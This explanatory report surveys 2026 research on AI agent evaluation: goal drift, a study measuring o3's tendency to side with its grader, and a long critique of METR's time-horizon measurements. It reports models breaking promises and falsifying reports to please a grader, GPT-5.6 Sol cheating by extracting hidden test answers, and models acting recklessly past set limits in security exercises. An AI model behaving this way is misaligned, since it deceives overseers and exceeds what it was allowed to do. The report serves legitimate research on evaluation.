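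Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more from the plainly stated profit goal than the two smaller models did, with scores above 0.9. The most effective messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. Some of this drift may therefore have been a trained tendency overriding the prompt, although the messages in the two versions of the test also differed.

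In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest cases it was slow to sell some of its old shares.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and the agents mostly drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense responses. This suggests, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, that agents drift because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, not because the instructions are far back in the text. The finding resembles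 the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which models made more mistakes when the text already contained their earlier ones.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (March 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, which showed almost no drift. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and had other models take over with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without visible reasoning continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with visible reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it.

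In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without visible reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet with visible reasoning usually switched. The first two were probably continuing the pattern of their earlier rounds, though an observer who saw only the later rounds might have taken them for unusually determined agents.

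The prediction view explains fairly well why some models inherited a goal from misleading text. It explains less well why GPT-5.1, given the same history, went back to its instructions. Systems that generate text one token at a time are therefore not necessarily easy to mislead.

### Siding with the grader

The experiments on drift concern goals given in the prompt, but in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a tendency produced by training. During training, a model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader (the process that scores its work) to reward. Both tendencies lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

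The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the model couldn't simply imitate an AI system that pleased its grader. The measure is:

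grader gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the grader opposes it

In both cases the other party has the opposite preference. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The team applied this to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. The gap changed much less when neither party was the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

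They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

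The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes several checks on the method. The researchers trained one model to favour the user, another to favour the grader and a third to favour OpenAI's leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each model favoured. The exception was the model trained to favour users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The grader gap was 86 points for a separate model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 for the original model.

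The versions of o3 had trained on the same documents and faced the same tasks, so the change between them must have come from reinforcement learning. The researchers found that several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, didn't account for the results. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results on the other two were mixed. All the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, so they don't show how strong the tendency would be in a task lasting days.

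The experiment doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show that a model invented its own goal, since training rewarded pleasing the grader.

### Persistence past set limits

In 2026 developers reported that models had gone beyond the limits they were given while pursuing assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that often kept trying where earlier ones would have stopped, so the company paused internal access until it had added safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that models in four security exercises had acted recklessly in pursuit of their tasks, but found no evidence that they had goals beyond those tasks.

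These cases fit the part of the definition about trying another way after an obstacle. The prompt set the objective, but how far a model would go to achieve it also depended on the model. In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

An agent can also keep pursuing its objective after forgetting its restrictions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer.

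A model's written reasons aren't enough to establish its aim. In July, Anthropic accepted its models' written statements that they thought they were in a simulation. Its investigators later restarted Mythos 5 from points within its run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

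## Measurements past one working day, 2026

When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, its suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. This hardly mattered then, because the best models completed fewer than a tenth of the tasks longer than about four hours. By late 2026 the best models' horizon had grown from about an hour to about a working week, and METR had repeatedly run short of tasks hard enough to measure it.

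### A larger suite in January

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. As a first step, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, adding 73 tasks to the original 170 and removing 15, for a total of 228. The new tasks were HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper. METR also revised 53 tasks. Most of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let agents cheat.

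The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three showed no clear difference. METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

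The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The extra long tasks narrowed the range most for the strongest model, Opus 4.5, where the top of the range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Most of the new estimates lie within the old ranges, but the older model's horizon fell and the newer models' horizons rose, which makes the trend steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released two years later, the horizon doubled about 5.1 times on the original suite and 6.5 times on the new one.

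METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% range of 107 to 161. Its estimate for models since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that longer trend still relies on the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest.

The models had not changed, so the shorter doubling time came mostly from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the two suites measure slightly different things because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but had no strict rule for choosing tasks. In January it already warned that the latest models failed relatively few tasks in the suite.

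### Claude Opus 4.6 and the edge of the suite

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The new estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

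Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that Opus 4.6 already made this forecast look much too conservative, although she didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and many of their human times are guesses.

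The range is wide because of saturation, which means that a model succeeds on so much of a test that the test can no longer measure it well. The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. When a suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of that length, successes on the shorter tasks and failures on the longer ones constrain the curve. If nearly all the tasks are shorter, the crossing point depends on a few results from the longest tasks or lies beyond the data.

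A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and on two of ten four-hour tasks. Model B succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and on six of ten 16-hour tasks. The middle row gives each model's horizon, found by drawing the type of curve METR uses through the model's two success rates. The other rows give the horizons if one of the ten longer tasks had turned out differently.

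| Result on the ten longer tasks | Horizon of model A | Horizon of model B |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer success | 44 minutes | 16 hours |
| As described | 60 minutes | 28 hours |
| One more success | 84 minutes | 141 hours |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of less than two for model A and almost nine for model B, whose estimate can rise much further than it can fall. METR's real calculation uses all the tasks, so a single result has less influence, but the range for Opus 4.6 is lopsided in the same way, from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate.

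The same reasoning helps explain why the correction in March mainly affected recent models. A small change in the slope of the curve can move a crossing point near the edge of the data by hours, but it barely moves one that has data on both sides.

METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its chart in April, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. When it added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A horizon above 16 hours still shows that a model succeeds on most of METR's tasks, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is 20 hours or 100, so it can't be used to rank two such models. The chart was also becoming less complete, as METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 by August. METR advises readers not to treat the chart as a full record of the most capable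 models.

### Rebuilding whole programs

One way past the limit is to use much larger tasks. Epoch AI and METR did this for programming with *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include small Unix tools, interpreters for programming languages, and software for bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression. Epoch AI believes the most complex ones would take a human engineer months without AI.

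The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. Suppose the program sorts the lines of a file. The documentation may not say what happens to blank lines, but the agent can find out by running the program on a file that contains some. It has no code to translate, so it has to design its own program that behaves the same way.

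Epoch AI scores the result on hundreds or thousands of tests per program, and the output must match the original's exactly. The agent can check its code against the visible tests as often as it likes, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden, so a program that only stored the answers to the visible ones would fail. Scoring takes place on a separate system without a copy of the original, so the agent's program can't pass by calling it. The agent also has no internet access. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

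The benchmark also allows far more computation than usual. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks, so an agent may fail only because it reached the limit. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI uses the 15 medium and large programs and has agents write each one in two programming languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. Agents get three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The scaffold shortens the history when it no longer fits in the context window.

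The best-documented result is for gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, written in about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, which would make the agent about six to 49 times as fast. The estimate is very rough, and nobody has timed a person on the task.

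The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command that edits dates. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree remains unsolved, though Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect. The rule is useful for ranking agents because it is unambiguous, but a nearly finished program can get the same score as one that barely runs.

A single attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's original experiments had no time limit, but the leaderboard now limits runs to seven days.

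Agents have not solved the whole benchmark, and memorisation may explain some of their successes. The target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code during pretraining. Epoch AI checked which programs the models seemed to have memorised. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. This is fair evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

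A more important limit is that the agents can settle any question about what the new program should do, immediately and exactly, by checking the original, much as Carlini's agents could with GCC. When programmers build something new, much of their work is deciding what the software should do. MirrorCode therefore shows that agents can keep a large program consistent over many hours when the specification is exact, but it tells us little about projects where someone still has to write the specification.

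### Evaluations without a reliable horizon

METR continued to test new models before release, but it could no longer learn much from a horizon measured on the old suite. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to what the model could do. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's tests. It occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which information and measures of success to focus on.

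METR couldn't set an upper limit because it had too few hard tasks. The results were consistent with an improvement roughly in line with the trend. METR also thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks.

Later that month, cheating made a time horizon even harder to interpret. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes both the scaffold's prompts and the model's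 own tendencies can affect how often a model cheats.

eWeek (2026) reported the consequences in July. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Such a large difference is possible because the curve is so sensitive near the top of the suite. Neither figure is a good estimate of ability. The first treats the model as unable to do every task on which it cheated, though it might have done some of them honestly. The second gives it credit for work it didn't do, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

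By September METR was relying on a wider mix of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report.

Three weeks later METR (2026) published an evaluation of whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to estimate how long a task the model could complete. It had access to the model for ten working days and tested it on five tasks. In one, an agent takes part in a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. In another, it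 works with a collection of conceptual arguments that people have rated.

A speed competition is less likely to saturate than a pass-or-fail task, because a better model can always try for a shorter training time. But a faster training run is hard to convert into hours of human work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the model's ability to do AI research at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. It concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic reports that outside testing was consistent with this, but METR's evidence was limited, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR had much more internal information for a later study of research at Anthropic, published in heavily redacted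 form in November. That study found that AI might be doubling the speed of the company's progress, according to Newsroom America.

METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 at about the same time as Opus 5.5. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check. It based this judgement mainly on the Speedrun task and on information from Anthropic, again without a time-horizon estimate.

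### The November update

On 20 November METR reported on horizons again, using a new task suite, TH2. The report by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and focuses on abilities relevant to AI research. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that test judgement, where models did worse. The longest tasks are hard to time. To time one 40-hour task with three people, METR would need three skilled workers for a week each, and some of them might fail. Relying more on estimated times makes a horizon depend more on the people who estimate them.

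In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the best models complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour horizon is close to an extrapolation from the earlier measurements. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra about seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In that time, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days, or to 46 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the starting figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours and the two suites contain different tasks. If the 40-hour figure is right, the best models reached the upper part of Cotra's January forecast with more than three months of the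 year left.

Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows in a year by this factor:

yearly factor = 2^(365 / d)

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

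Small differences in doubling time compound, so after two years a one-hour horizon would become about 11 hours at the first rate, 48 at the second and 100 at the third. News reports have sometimes confused these rates. Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute a doubling time of about four months to METR's original chart, but the original paper gave seven months. Four months is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023.

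The rows of the table cover different periods and tasks, so they don't establish that progress sped up steadily. For models released since 2024, METR had already calculated a doubling time of 109 days on its original suite and 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, matches the first and is longer than the second. There is fairly good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2024 than they did between 2019 and 2023, but much weaker evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

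Uncertainty about the human times has little effect on the overall growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of those times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

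## How far the measured horizons can be trusted

A time horizon combines how often a model succeeds with how long people take, and critics have found problems with both measurements. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but an error whose factor grows with task length does.

### Few tasks where they matter most

During 2025 the best models' horizon rose from about one hour to more than four. Shashwat Goel pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but it failed all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity exercises, and this brought its 50% horizon down to 59 minutes. Goel suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such skills because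 people can misuse them.

Goel also argued that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend. One reader of the post disagreed, noting that the trend depends on when a model solves an extra task, which the curve doesn't determine. Another, who also disagreed, removed the tasks that take people under a minute and found that average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 on the full set. But human time then explained 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%.

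In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa acknowledged that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. METR had estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are slightly more certain, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models.

### The shape of the curve

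Results on very short tasks can also change the estimate at the long end. In a March note for METR, Alexander Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Failing a few very easy tasks can lengthen a model's measured 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so the best fit to those failures is a flatter curve, which crosses 50% later. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. When Barry tried other reasonable curves on recent models, their 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

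Jonas Moss, however, argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's figures for the 80% horizon are about ten times too high. The length of the horizon depends on how it is defined. It could be the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a task picked at random from those of that length. A random task may be unusually hard, which lowers the second figure. For what was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, compared with METR's 42 minutes. A METR researcher replied in the post's discussion that METR's method is closer to the second definition, but couldn't explain why Moss's figure for it was so low.

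### Human times that nobody measured

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January suite. METR used an expert's estimate for those tasks.

Barry compared the estimates with measured times for tasks where METR had both. As far as the measurements could show, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take anywhere from two hours to 32. Measured times are also uncertain. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. On Barry's model of these errors, the geometric mean of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6.

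Even random errors in task lengths can bias a horizon. The tasks recorded as longest are partly those whose times were overestimated, so a model that completes them may get too much credit. When Barry capped task lengths at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%. Barry also tried adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, but Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizons.

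A consistent error in the times for long tasks would affect the growth rate more. Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. The table shows how the doubling time would change if the shorter times were correct but the long tasks took people half as long as METR recorded, so that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours instead of 12.

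| Period | With a 12-hour horizon | With a 6-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 (one year) | 3.3 months | 4.6 months |
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 (seven years) | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |

The same error increases the recent doubling time by almost 40% but the long-run doubling time by less than 10%. The evidence for a recent acceleration is therefore weaker than the evidence for long-run growth.

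### Who the testers were and how METR paid them

*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, argues that the human completion times are too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited the 140 testers for the HCAST tasks mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and the original study used only about three successful attempts per task. The group is too small and unusual to represent software engineers in general.

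Witkin also objects that METR rewarded testers for working slowly by paying them $50 to $100 an hour. METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but only one person per task could win the speed bonus. The success bonus was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time testers spent on the task, and the speed bonus was twice as much.

Suppose a tester's base rate is $80 an hour and the average time for a task is four hours. A tester who succeeds in five hours earns $560, or $112 an hour. One who succeeds in three hours earns $400, or $133 an hour, and the total rises to $720 if nobody was faster. Working slowly pays more for that task, as Witkin says, but less per hour, so a tester with other paid work available had a reason to finish quickly. The pay scheme may have lengthened some times, but it isn't clear whether it lengthened or shortened them overall.

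Witkin's stronger objection is that the testers were new to the work, which matters because METR's staff fixed problems in their own software 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors did. Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster than the testers and thinks different reasonable conventions for human times could change horizons by more than 25%.

METR's usual defence is that such errors affect the size of the horizons but not their growth. Witkin replies that specialists might save a great deal of time on long tasks and almost none on short ones, which would make the real growth slower. A simple formula shows how much slower. Suppose a task with a recorded time of t minutes would take a specialist tᵃ minutes, where a is less than 1. Each recorded doubling is then only a fraction a of a real one, so:

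real doubling time = measured doubling time / a

If the time specialists need for a task scales as the measured human time to the power a, then the doubling time based on specialists' speed is the measured doubling time divided by a. If specialists are no faster on a one-minute task but five times as fast on a 16-hour task, a is about 0.77, and a measured doubling time of seven months becomes about nine. If they are 18 times as fast on the 16-hour task, a is about 0.58 and the doubling time becomes about 12 months.

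Kwa expects such errors to have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. The calculation supports this for moderate errors but not for the largest ones. The true effect is probably smaller than in either example, since METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge, while fixing METR's own software requires a lot. Even in the worse case, horizons still grow exponentially, doubling about once a year.

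### Failed human attempts

METR calculates a task's length only from the times of people who completed it. Suppose one tester finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after eight. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2.4 hours. If the third tester would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean for all three would be at least 3.6 hours.

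Kwa accepts that using the failures this way would increase the estimated task lengths, but METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In a reanalysis published on LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. Witkin's objections suggest that the horizons should be shorter, but this correction lengthens them, so correcting all the known problems wouldn't necessarily produce shorter horizons.

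*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human failures differently. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the human testers. This is the point where their two fitted curves cross:

log₂ t = (α_model − α_human) / (β_model − β_human)

Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But as the slope of a model's curve approaches the slope of the human curve, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon rises sharply. The result therefore depends heavily on the human success rates, which METR gives little weight because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

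### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The 228 tasks come from 79 families of similar tasks, so they provide less evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would. METR's weights and ranges already allow for this, and Barry found that removing the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

The results of a model's repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. Based on the fitted curves, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83%. Researchers may therefore learn little more from eight attempts at a task than from one. This doesn't distort METR's estimates much, because METR fits its curve to the share of attempts that succeeded and gives a task no extra weight for having more attempts.

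### Tasks that models may have seen

A model that saw a task's solution during training may succeed without the ability the task is meant to test. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. Witkin infers from this that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk that models have seen them.

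METR's own count for the January suite is lower, at 34 tasks with public instructions and solutions, about 15% of the total. When Barry recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, some of them upward. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of that drop came from the RE-Bench machine learning problems. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one of the four and 100% at the other three. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks, so Barry thinks the results are probably genuine. But if they are, a few tasks that happened to suit one model added almost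 five hours to its horizon.

Goel pointed out that developers can also raise a model's score without using the tasks themselves. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and AI companies already train models heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning. Kwa similarly argues that any task software can score can serve as a training exercise, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't favour models trained this way.

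The table shows how some of Barry's changes affect the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for random error in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Public tasks left out and random error corrected | 5.3 hours |

These figures all fall within METR's published range of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just does.

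### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. On a chart of difficulty against the logarithm of human time, this is a straight line. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on the results of 26 language models. Their simpler method replaces the logarithm with a function f that can bend:

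log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty. It can never fall as tasks get longer, but otherwise the data determine its shape. Each language model has its own ability, α, but all models share the same β and f. A fuller method also lets individual tasks be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and accounts for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts.

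The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In that region, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a language model, possibly because people spent much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions. An easy task with long instructions could take a person as long as a harder one with short instructions.

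Because part of the curve is flat, equal proportional increases in the horizon can require different gains in ability. Suppose that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty on the steep part of the curve, but only a fifth of a unit on the flat part. A rise from three to 30 minutes is about 3.3 doublings on the flat part, so it requires about 0.7 units of extra ability. A rise from 30 minutes to five hours is also about 3.3 doublings, but on the steep part, so it requires 3.3 units. The two increases look the same on METR's chart, although the first is a much smaller gain. These numbers are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian draw the same conclusion from the real curve.

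To test the new methods, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each method to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Keeping each family within one group prevented a method from doing well just because it had been fitted to a very similar task.

The researchers compared the methods on four scores. The first was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the actual result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second also measured how accurately each method predicted success overall, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The last two measured how well the 50% and 80% horizons separated successes from failures. The researchers calculated each score under three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 comparisons.

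Both new methods beat the straight line in all 12. The straight-line method in this test was also a strong one, because it gave all the language models the same slope, which Barry had already found to predict better than METR's separate slopes. For most individual language models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the combined results.

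The new methods change the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction does little to help determine how long the latest horizons are.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither their methods nor METR's use a model's release date to calculate its horizon, so the trend over time isn't built into the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the models' abilities, the values of α, to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its hours and minutes are wrong.

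A model with a horizon ten times as long also isn't necessarily ten times as capable, just as someone who takes ten times as long as a colleague to make the same repair isn't necessarily ten times worse at programming.

The flat region also shows a risk in adding longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November. The curve could be flat or unusually steep beyond 30 hours, where the January suite had no tasks, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect either.

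### Growth rates and single estimates

ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact and found that this changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis allowed for tasks with few successful attempts, only failed attempts, or lengths that METR had estimated.

Individual horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks widened their ranges by 14%. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as testers typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. METR's January estimate for GPT-5, 214 minutes, could then fall to about an hour and a half or rise to more than eight hours.

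ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether stronger testers had worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If stronger testers did work on them, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. This is the reverse of Witkin's concern about specialists.

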